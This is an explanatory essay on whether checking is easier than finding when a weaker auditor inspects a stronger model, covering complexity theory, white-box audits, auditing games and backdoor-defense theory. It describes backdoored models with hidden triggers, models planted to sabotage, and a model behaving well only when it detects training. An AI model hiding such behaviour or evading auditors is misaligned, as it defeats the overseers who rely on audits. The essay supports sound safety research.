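# Whether checking is easier than finding when a weaker auditor reads a stronger model's internals

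## What does it mean that checking is easier than finding?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. No programmer wrote its rules. Its developers can print every number and still be unable to explain why the network gives a particular answer, or to rule out that some rare input would make it behave badly. Auditing a model means trying to answer such questions. The auditor is the person or AI system that inspects a model and reports on it, and the subject model is the one being inspected. The capability gap is how much better the subject model is than its auditor at the tasks that matter.

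Computer scientists have long observed that, for many problems, checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one. Hopes that a weaker auditor can audit a stronger model rest on this observation. If it also holds for claims about what happens inside a network, an auditor could be much less capable than the model and still audit it successfully.

### Problems with quick checks

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the observation with a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a person an hour to solve but seconds to check once the grid is filled in. Computer scientists make the idea exact by counting steps. They call a procedure quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, whereas trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no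 choices takes 2^100 steps, or about a million trillion trillion.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every true "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that lets a computer confirm the "yes" quickly, and where no evidence passes the check if the answer is "no". For the question "does this Sudoku have a solution?", where the grid can be any size, a completed grid is the certificate. The definition doesn't limit how hard the certificate is to find.

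The class coNP is the mirror image: here every true "no" has a certificate. A problem called 3-SAT shows why computer scientists keep the two apart. Take n switches and a list of conditions, each of which names three switches and a position for each, and counts as met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Can any setting of the switches meet all the conditions at once? A setting that works proves the "yes". If no setting works, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove it, and most researchers suspect that none exists. The same split divides the claim that some input triggers bad behaviour in a network from the claim that no input does. (A checker who can put questions to whoever supplies the evidence, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof, can sometimes confirm much more than a fixed certificate allows.)

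### The factors of a 270-digit number

Factoring is the standard example of the gap between finding and checking. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, made by multiplying large secret primes, and offered cash to anyone who could recover the primes, according to Scientific American. RSA-896 is a later number of the same kind, 896 bits long. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored it using the company's model Claude and a pool of idle graphics processors (GPUs), 16 days after the previous record fell, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Claude adapted existing factoring software to the GPUs. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That works out to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

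In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) prints the number and its two prime factors, 135 digits each, in a few lines. A computer can multiply the factors in far less than a second. A person could do it on paper with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications. The first gives the correct last digit, since both factors end in 9, 9 × 9 = 81, and RSA-896 ends in 1. The person checking doesn't need to know how the factoring software works or whether Claude is trustworthy. This independence makes certificates attractive to anyone who has to oversee a system more capable than themselves.

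Factoring is also an unusually easy case for checking. A complete list of a number's prime factors shows whether the number has a prime factor below a given limit, and fast tests can confirm that each factor listed is prime. Both yes and no answers to that question can therefore be checked quickly, which puts it in both NP and coNP, whereas no one has shown that 3-SAT is in coNP.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, though, and there is now some doubt that it is. Ivezic judged in September that ordinary computers still could not break the 2048-bit RSA keys in everyday use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026 the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to newer encryption after private warnings from AI companies. The agency's statement refers to recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic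 systems currently in use" without naming them. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the statement, which claims less than that headline, and notes that no AI company has publicly announced a break of RSA. Such a break would make factors easy to find, but checking them would still take one multiplication.

### What the conjecture covers

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can answer a question quickly doesn't need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, so that P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 this is still a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, then raised it a point when models at the same two companies proved VP ≠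 VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close, and also that new algorithms would break some of the cryptography now in use. Both could happen, because P ≠ NP would mean only that at least one problem in NP is hard in its worst cases, and factoring, which some cryptography relies on, need not be one.

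The refuted assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any procedure for 3-SAT must, in the worst case, take a number of steps exponential in the number of switches. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gave a procedure that does better than that on large enough inputs, and OpenAI had announced one of its own the day before. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, showed that OpenAI's procedure still tries every combination when there are fewer than 2^131071 switches and conditions. That number is nearly 40,000 digits long, and no computer could store an input of that size. A theorem can therefore promise a faster procedure without reducing the work of finding an answer in practice. Basu and Sabin make the same point about the conjecture itself, noting that a proof that P equals NP might not come with a shortcut anyone could use.

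For auditing, the more important limit comes from the definition of NP, which includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The conjecture is that some of these problems are hard to solve. Nothing follows about a question chosen for another reason, such as whether a network is safe to deploy, until someone can describe what the certificate would be. Even closely related questions can differ in how easy they are to check. Anybody who knows the rules of chess can look at a finished game and see who won. It is harder to check a claim that White can force a win from a position halfway through, because the evidence has to cover every reply Black might make, and nobody knows how to make it short in general.

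Some researchers think checking is easier than finding well beyond NP. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many domains. He started with P and NP, then pointed out that spectators can judge sport they could never play as well themselves, and that people can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one. The example closest to auditing is computer code. A reviewer may miss a bug in a large program, but if an assistant names the line and an input that makes it fail, confirming the bug is fairly easy. Leike also had some data showing that people who received critiques written by a language model found more flaws in summaries than people working alone, though he described the effect as still rather subtle.

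Leike granted that the principle has exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and he didn't know whether anyone has a good way of telling which economic policies are good. He also expected training based on human ratings to start failing once tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably on their own. AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but people's unaided ability to evaluate them doesn't keep pace. His proposed solution still relies on checking being easier than finding, with AI assistants pointing out possible flaws and people confirming them. His examples mostly concern products and performances, whose quality is visible from the outside. A network's internal computation has no such visible measure of quality, so it's not obvious that the examples carry over.

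### Weights, activations and gradients

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple fixed function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights are numbers adjusted during training, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the lists passed between layers, and they change with each input. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the probability that a chatbot complies with a dangerous request, would change if a particular weight, activation or part of the input changed slightly.

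An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor read and alter the weights and activations, compute gradients, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. The standard early case for giving auditors white-box access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading systems had worked mainly by sending queries. Some in industry preferred to keep access limited. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

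Casper and colleagues base much of their argument on the number of possible inputs. A model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 can receive about 10^94 different prompts of twenty pieces. Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which prompts matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses have often failed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Query results can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the flaw.

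White-box access lets the auditor do things that queries do not allow. The auditor can use gradients to find small changes to an input that push the model toward a bad output, instead of trying inputs blindly. The auditor can also alter activations directly and see what the model does, without having to find a text that would produce that internal state. Fine-tuning can bring out a harmful ability that the model has but does not normally show. The auditor can also try to trace the mechanism behind a behaviour, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box access permits substantially more scrutiny than queries alone, and the case is strong for searches that use gradients or fine-tuning.

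Access to the weights is still not a certificate. Anyone could read all 270 digits of RSA-896 years before anyone knew its factors. The number contained all the information needed to find them, but finding them still took 30 GPU-years. A file of weights may also contain the answer without making it easy to find, and people don't agree on what that answer would look like, as they do for the factors of a number.

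### What a weaker auditor lacks

An auditor can have too little access, computing power or capability, and each shortage has a different remedy. Access is a legal and commercial matter, and a developer can provide it by opening the model up. The developer can keep its only copy and still offer what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where auditors run whatever procedures they like on the model but cannot take the weights away. Computing power costs money. A university group might hold a complete copy of a large model but have no machines big enough to compute its gradients, so Casper and colleagues list computing resources separately, as a form of technical assistance to auditors. Capability is harder to supply, and an auditor without enough of it could have every weight and a full data centre and still fail to recognise what the subject model is computing.

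Complexity theory usually represents a weak checker as one limited to few computing steps, so its theorems apply most directly to an auditor that lacks computing power. It is less clear whether they apply to an auditor that has plenty of computing power but too little understanding, because more time may not help much if the auditor lacks the concept needed to make sense of a calculation.

Several kinds of auditor could be weaker than the model they inspect. Outside auditors, whom Casper and colleagues have in mind, rely on their own skills and whatever AI tools they can get, and the developer's newest model may well be stronger than both. Developers might use an older model, which they have had time to study and come to trust, to inspect a newer one that they don't yet trust. Asking the new model to audit itself would be circular, because a model with a hidden flaw might leave it out of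 the report. States or rival developers might also agree to limit what their AI systems can do and use AI inspectors to verify compliance. An inspector would examine the other party's model on the spot and report only whether it complies, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which favours a system that both have studied for a long time, and such a system would probably be weaker than the models it inspects.

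One view is that checking remains easier than finding in all these settings, because a weaker auditor with white-box access can test claims about a stronger model's internals, even claims it could never have come up with itself. The opposing view is that an auditor must be nearly as capable as the model to understand its computation, so a much weaker one could not tell a true account of the internals from a plausible false one.

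## Is auditing a network's internals checking or finding?

An audit involves both checking and finding. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code unless a request contains one particular customer's name, in which case it leaves a security hole. An auditor who knows nothing about this has four jobs. The auditor first has to propose the hypothesis that a customer's name could matter, and then locate evidence, such as the name itself or the part of the network that responds to it. The auditor then has to check the evidence, for instance by running the same request with and without the name and comparing the code. Before the model goes into use, someone will also want the auditor to certify that the audit missed nothing.

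Only checking the evidence is clearly checking, like multiplying two factors to confirm their product. The name is short, a few runs are enough, and the auditor doesn't need to understand how the network recognises the name or trust whoever suggested it. Proposing and locating are both finding. Certifying requires a verdict on all the inputs and mechanisms that the auditor never looked at, so it isn't simply checking, even though it ends in a yes or a no. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers list this problem, under the question "Did our audit catch everything?", as one of two major challenges for audits, along with the amount of human research time they take.

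White-box access mainly helps an auditor locate something they already suspect is there. If an auditor suspects that some name is a trigger, gradients may help them find the name, but the suspicion has to come from somewhere else.

### The auditing game

In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed testing auditors with an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another has to find and describe it. He took the idea from an interpretability team at OpenAI that had tried it on image classifiers. For example, one researcher might alter a network so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague would then have to work out the change from the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it got wrong.

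Hubinger's version uses language models and three people. A judge writes down how the model should behave, for example that it should complete text the way an average person on the internet would. An attacker fine-tunes the model or edits its weights so that it breaks this specification, aiming for the worst violation that the auditor will miss. The auditor gets the altered model with all its internals, but not the training data or the original model, and describes what is wrong. The judge then scores the description. If the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics and the auditor reported only that it talks about politics too much, Hubinger would give a medium-low score. If the attacker planted wrong capitals for countries and the auditor found and reported them by inspecting the model's stored facts, the score would be high.

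In this game, the auditor has to find the change, while the judge only has to check the auditor's answer, because the attacker has revealed the change to the judge. The attacker keeps anything that could serve as a certificate, such as a trigger phrase or the altered training data. Hubinger let the auditor run the model on inputs it chose, and left it to the attacker to plant flaws that such tests wouldn't reveal. He wanted to measure how well an auditor can understand everything about a model, whereas most interpretability work at the time showed how well researchers could understand some part of one.

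The game has become a standard way to test auditing methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models with planted behaviours that the models don't confess to when asked. The game is easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor usually knows that there is something to find. Anthropic removed that hint in a 2026 game by mixing three models trained to sabotage the company with two benign ones, which the auditor also had to recognise. "Benign" meant only that nobody had planted sabotage in those two models, so they could still have had serious flaws.

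A reader of Hubinger's proposal raised the opposite problem. Real models violate a broad specification in many ways unrelated to the attacker, so an auditor could keep reporting genuine flaws and never find the planted one.

### Wentworth and Christiano on whether checking is easier

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the P versus NP conjecture has given people the wrong intuition. NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the conjecture supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. Wentworth considers this much less impressive than the usual slogan that checking is easier than finding. He offered the halting problem as a counterexample to the slogan. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

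Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety mathematically, answered in the comments. He thinks most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He also pointed out that people who delegate work don't have to judge the hard cases. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. If they ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one they get does, they can send it back.

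Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes more from the words "for all" than from borderline cases. A checker has to be right about every possible input, including those an adversary chose to fool it. Such an adversary would submit work that looks fine, so the customer would have no reason to send it back. Wentworth also doubted the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If a missed error carried the death penalty, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

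Christiano answered that, on those terms, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He attributed most of the difficulty to the fact that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to watch everywhere. His remedy, like Leike's, is to have AI systems point out the flaws, because a correct claim that a program has a security problem is quite easy to confirm in practice. He added that a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough for delegation.

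He then asked for a counterexample, software with a vulnerability so subtle that people would struggle to confirm it even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth said that he wouldn't expect to notice such cases if they existed, so their apparent absence proves little. He also cited jury trials, which he regards as wildly unreliable, as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct objection when a lawyer raises one. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. If a claim about a vulnerability is too hard to follow, the person making it can prove it by carrying out the attack.

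Christiano seems right that, in audits, a correct claim of a flaw is usually easy to confirm. That helps with checking evidence, but it leaves proposing and locating to the assistants, who must be able to find the flaw and willing to report it. His other replies fit audits less well. A customer can reject unclear code and ask for clearer code, but developers don't know how to train an equally capable network that is easy to read, so an auditor who rejects a network may get another just as opaque. Whether a chance of detection is enough depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. If ten independent audits each have a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one catches it is about 65%. But ten audits of one network with the same tools aren't independent, and all ten would miss a flaw that those tools can't detect.

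Another commenter objected that P and NP classify questions, not particular methods of proving the answers. With one fixed method, writing proofs can be easier than checking them. But if the checker may choose any reliable method, checking can't be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the finder's procedure. This is correct but of little help to a weaker auditor, who may be unable to run that procedure.

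Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traced most of the differences between his and Christiano's views of AI to their dispute over how easy checking is. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws he would have paid to fix. In his view, manufacturers have no reason to fix them because buyers don't know what to look for. (Leike had drawn the opposite lesson from the ease of choosing a smartphone.) Wentworth expects AI systems' work on alignment to disappoint in the same way, because the people who delegate it don't fully understand what they want. He put roughly zero probability on Christiano being right about how easy checking is, but still thought that handing most alignment work to AI had a significant chance of succeeding. One commenter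 said that studying popular products closely had mostly turned up clever features they hadn't noticed.

The discussion under that post also separated two meanings of "hard problem". One participant argued that most real problems lie outside NP, since a shopper can't write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best choice for the shopper's long-term values. Another answered that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem. Counting the solutions to a logic puzzle may take longer than the age of the universe, but anyone can describe the procedure, whereas no one can describe even a slow procedure for picking the best refrigerator. Auditors meet both kinds of difficulty. Nobody has an exact test for whether a network is safe to deploy. But auditors can ask exactly whether any permitted input pushes a certain output above 0.9, and complexity theorists can work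 out how hard such questions are.

### Forty yes-or-no inputs

An existence claim states that some combination of inputs triggers bad behaviour, and an absence claim states that none does. Suppose a network has 40 binary inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations. Anyone who knows the bad combination can prove the existence claim with a single run. If the developer then repairs the network and asks an auditor to confirm that no bad combination remains, an auditor using only test runs would need to try all 1.1 trillion. That would take nearly 13 days at a million runs per second, and with 60 inputs it would take more than 36,000 years. Spot checks add very little, because a million runs on random combinations would have had only about a one in a million chance of hitting the original bad one.

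An auditor who can read the weights can sometimes prove much faster that a network never misbehaves. Suppose the network just multiplies each binary input by a weight, adds up the results, and misbehaves if the total passes some threshold. The auditor can set every input with a positive weight to 1 and every other input to 0, which gives the largest total the network can produce. If that total stays below the threshold, this one run proves that no input can cause misbehaviour. An auditor with only black-box access could make the same run but wouldn't know from it that every other input is safe.

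White-box access can therefore let an auditor prove an absence claim with little computation. This method requires each input to push the total in a fixed direction. In a network with several layers, the same input can raise or lower a later result depending on the other inputs, so the auditor can no longer choose the worst case one input at a time.

### Hard questions about networks with nothing hidden

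Many networks use a function called ReLU between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether any input in a permitted range makes a ReLU network produce an output in a given range. If the output range describes misbehaviour, a "yes" is an existence claim and a "no" is an absence claim. The question is in NP because a checker can confirm a "yes" by running the network on a bad input. Katz and colleagues proved that it is also NP-complete, which means that a quick procedure for answering it would give quick procedures for every problem in NP.

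Their proof turns any 3-SAT puzzle into a network. Each switch becomes an input. For each condition, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 if the corresponding switch is in its named position and 0 if it isn't. The network then computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three switches are in the wrong position, this comes to 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is right, the part inside max() is at most 0 and the result is 1. A final neuron adds the results for all the conditions. With 50 conditions, the output reaches 50 only if one setting of the switches meets them all. (Katz and colleagues add a few more neurons to handle inputs between 0 and 1.) So asking whether the network can output 50 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

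This network's weights are simple numbers, all visible to the auditor, who could explain exactly what every neuron does and still not know whether the output ever reaches 50. Much interpretability research aims to understand each part, which can fall well short of certifying the whole. Certifying that the output never reaches 50 is hard because there is no known form of short evidence that works for every "no" answer in 3-SAT, though under the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture, some very unlikely absences do have short explanations. AI models found faster procedures for 3-SAT in 2026, but these don't run in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-complete and, if P ≠ NP, hard in its worst cases.

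Some evidence about a network is hard even to check. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines questions that people ask about a single decision. In its example, a journal uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. An author might hear that the system rejected a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered. Barceló and colleagues call such a set of features a sufficient reason. The explanation is short and easy to understand, but it is true only if the system would reject every possible paper with those two features.

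They compared neural networks with two kinds of model that people usually consider easier to interpret. A decision tree evaluates one condition at a time until it reaches an answer, and a linear model is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the network with the fast test above. In the table, "quick" means the same as in the definition of P.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
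|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Are these particular features a sufficient reason for it? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| Does it have a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many settings of the others give a "yes"? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

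The claim that changing at most k features can reverse a network's decision is an existence claim, and the changed input proves it. The claim that a set of features is a sufficient reason for the decision is a kind of absence claim, because it is true only if no setting of the other features reverses the decision. Asking whether a short sufficient reason exists therefore means asking whether there is a short list of features such that, for every setting of the others, the decision stays the same. Questions of this "is there an X such that, for every Y" form belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP. The short list doesn't work as a certificate, because checking it is itself coNP-complete. The hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems, are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle.

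A weak auditor can check an input that makes the model misbehave by running the model on it, but checking an explanation meant to hold for every input may be as hard as proving that no exception exists. The table also shows that even simple models can be hard to interpret. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for decision trees, and exact counting is hard for linear models. Barceló and colleagues note that an approximate count is quick for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

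Besides asking about inputs, an auditor with white-box access will also want to know which neurons are responsible for a behaviour. A part of a network that accounts for some behaviour is called a circuit, and the search for one is called circuit discovery. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed this task in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete if it only has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't make it tractable in general, and neither does accepting a circuit that is close to the smallest.

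Some questions about internals are quick to answer. An auditor with two lists of example inputs can find neurons that respond strongly to everything on one list and nothing on the other by running the examples and reading the activations. Adolfi and colleagues also found a weaker version of circuit discovery that is quick. It asks for a circuit that matches the network on a given input, plus one neuron in it whose removal would break the match. The auditor can put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the output changes, the auditor switches some back on, and otherwise switches off more. Each run halves the range in which the break must lie, so a million neurons take about 20 runs. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

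Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods, which remove parts of a network one at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes, mostly solve this weaker problem. That would explain why such methods often produce circuits that look faithful in tests but diverge from the network on other inputs. An auditor who tests a circuit on a thousand examples has checked only those examples, while the claim that the circuit explains the behaviour usually covers many more.

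### Trained networks need not be worst cases

If P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out any quick procedure that gives the right answer for every network, but they leave open whether one could work on the networks developers train. The 3-SAT network in the proof was not trained to do anything useful. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work.

Katz and colleagues themselves proved absence claims about networks with a practical purpose. A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its number along, or off, giving 0, so checking every combination in a network with 300 such neurons would mean checking 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Their program, Reluplex, splits a problem into cases only when it has to, and can often ignore many of the neurons. They ran it on 45 networks of that size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They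 proved, for example, that the system always reports the aircraft clear of conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since applied this kind of tool to circuits. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a verification program to check whether any input in a given region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If the program proves that none does, the auditor has a guarantee that the outputs stay within that tolerance across the whole region. On standard vision networks, they found circuits with this guarantee, while circuits found by the usual sampling methods could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

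They also show that a circuit can easily seem as small as possible when it isn't. In a toy example, the network's answer is its second input, x₂. A three-part circuit computes this by combining x₂ with two copies of x₁ that cancel out. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so each part seems necessary, but removing both leaves x₂, the right answer. An auditor who tests parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that x₁ matters to the network's answer.

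The guarantees of Hadad and colleagues cover small regions around known inputs, and their vision networks are of a kind commonly used to test verification tools. A backdoor trigger in a language model could lie far from any input the auditor included. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have internal structure that makes general circuit questions easier, but they judged that the evidence so far pointed the other way. They see more promise in asking less demanding questions, or in finding particular features of real networks that make the computation easier. To find sufficient circuits that have to match on only one input, auditors could also translate the problem into a logic problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The problem of finding circuits that match on all inputs has no such quick translation,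 unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different turn out to be the same.

### Which backdoors an efficient defender can catch

Deliberately planted flaws are different because an attacker can design them to be as hard to find as possible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws escape every efficient auditor, even one with full white-box access.

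In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions under which defence is still possible. They changed the auditor's task from deciding whether a model has a backdoor somewhere to deciding whether one particular input is the trigger. The defender sees both the model and the input when the model is about to process it, so it doesn't have to find the trigger among all possible inputs. It also doesn't have to certify the model in advance, provided that it can monitor every input and block the suspicious ones.

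They define the task as a game about a class of functions that give yes-or-no answers, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class, which must give a different answer from the original on the trigger and may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
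4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender has white-box access because it gets a complete description of the function. The game is winnable because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions would be symmetric, and the defender would have no basis for calling one of them normal.

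Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender wins almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and can't do so otherwise. In a very flexible class, an attacker can change one answer without changing the rest, and the resulting function looks as normal as any other in the class.

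The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender runs the given function on a modest number of random inputs, fits a new function from the same class to the outputs, and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. Since the backdoor affects so few inputs, the sample will probably miss it, and the new function will tend to behave like the original function without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the given function's output, the defender flags the input.

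Fitting the new function can take exponential time, so this defence is efficient only for classes that can be learned quickly. Christiano and colleagues proved that any class with an efficient learning algorithm, one that reliably finds a good approximation from random examples, also has an efficient defender. The converse is false, because they constructed an artificial class that has an efficient defender but no efficient learning algorithm, although evaluating its functions requires a huge random table.

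Decision trees are a more natural case of defence being easier than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can follow the suspicious input down the tree, count the questions it takes to reach an answer, and reject the input if the path is unusually long. If the trigger had a path of at most ten questions in both the original tree and the backdoored one, those questions would involve at most 20 of the input's features. Every input with the same values for those features would also get different answers from the two trees, and at least one input in 2^20, or about a million, has those values. An attacker who may change fewer answers than this therefore needs a longer path in at least one of the trees. Long paths are rare for ordinary inputs: in a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of taking 30 questions or more. So if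 the defender sees a very long path, a backdoor is the more likely explanation.

This check takes about as long as running the tree once and doesn't require running it on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. A weak auditor could carry it out without understanding what the tree is for. But the researchers have few other examples of mechanistic defences, and one of their colleagues found a backdoored logical formula in which each step looks ordinary on random inputs. A defender who looked only for rare patterns at single steps would miss the backdoor, and might have to rewrite the formula to find it.

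No efficient defender exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, again under cryptographic assumptions. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, not the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. Barceló and colleagues showed how to convert any Boolean circuit quickly into an equivalent neural network, so the same limit applies to neural networks as a class. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender exists for circuits with far fewer layers, where the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

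Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because no attacker plants such behaviour for a randomly chosen trigger. A defence that relearns the model may also fail, because a similar learning process produced the behaviour. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could identify the part of the network that detects training. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a flaw as well hidden as their theorem allows, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. An auditor working with the developer may also have the complete training history, including the data withheld under Hubinger's rules, which might be enough to recognise a trigger that can't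 be found from the weights alone.

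## Why might understanding a network take capability like its own?

The hardness results for circuits and backdoors apply to every auditor with limited computing time, including one more capable than the subject model. A different worry is that weaker auditors won't understand what they read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that an AI smarter than people in some domain considers more possibilities than they can check. If people could work out every effect of its plan before it acted, it would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. He compared such plans to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Someone then could study a correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physical laws that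 nobody knew at the time. He also thought the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were very likely so alien that they wouldn't translate well into human thinking, even if someone could see past the numbers.

The claim about plans doesn't hold for checking in general. A person can fully understand an answer without being able to produce it, as with the factors of RSA-896. Yudkowsky's point is that plans act on the real world, which people know only partly. A network's internals are different, since the weights fix every step and an auditor can rerun any of them. But a weaker auditor may lack the model's knowledge, its concepts, or the ability to predict what it will do.

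### An original painting

Christiano described the knowledge problem in 2016 under the name informed oversight. Anyone who scores an AI system's actions needs to be able to learn everything the system knows about how good each action is. His example is a system asked to produce original art. Even an overseer who is a better artist than the system may not notice that a painting borrows heavily from an obscure work, and would then reward plagiarism. If the system looked at other paintings while it worked, the overseer can inspect the record of which ones. But if training stored the obscure work's details in the weights, no such record exists, and Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques to recover the information.

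Greater capability doesn't solve this. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a Sudoku with many solutions. A weak system solves it and hands over only some of the filled squares, which count as correct if they fit any complete solution. The stronger overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will usually find a different solution from the weaker system's, and so can't tell whether the squares it was given are part of one.

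In the Sudoku case, the system can show the rest of its grid. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that other cases have no such remedy. Suppose the system must output a 256-bit string that isn't the scrambled form of any short message, where scrambling is easy to do and very hard to undo. If the system cheats, the message proves it, but an honest system has no short proof that it didn't cheat. The overseer could still find out by watching the system work. If the system drew the string at random, the chance that it matches the scrambled form of any 64-bit message is about one in 2^192. Evidence of how an output was produced can therefore support a claim that something is absent, even when nobody could prove that claim from the output alone. The Arbital entry adds that this only works if the overseer understands something about how the system thinks.

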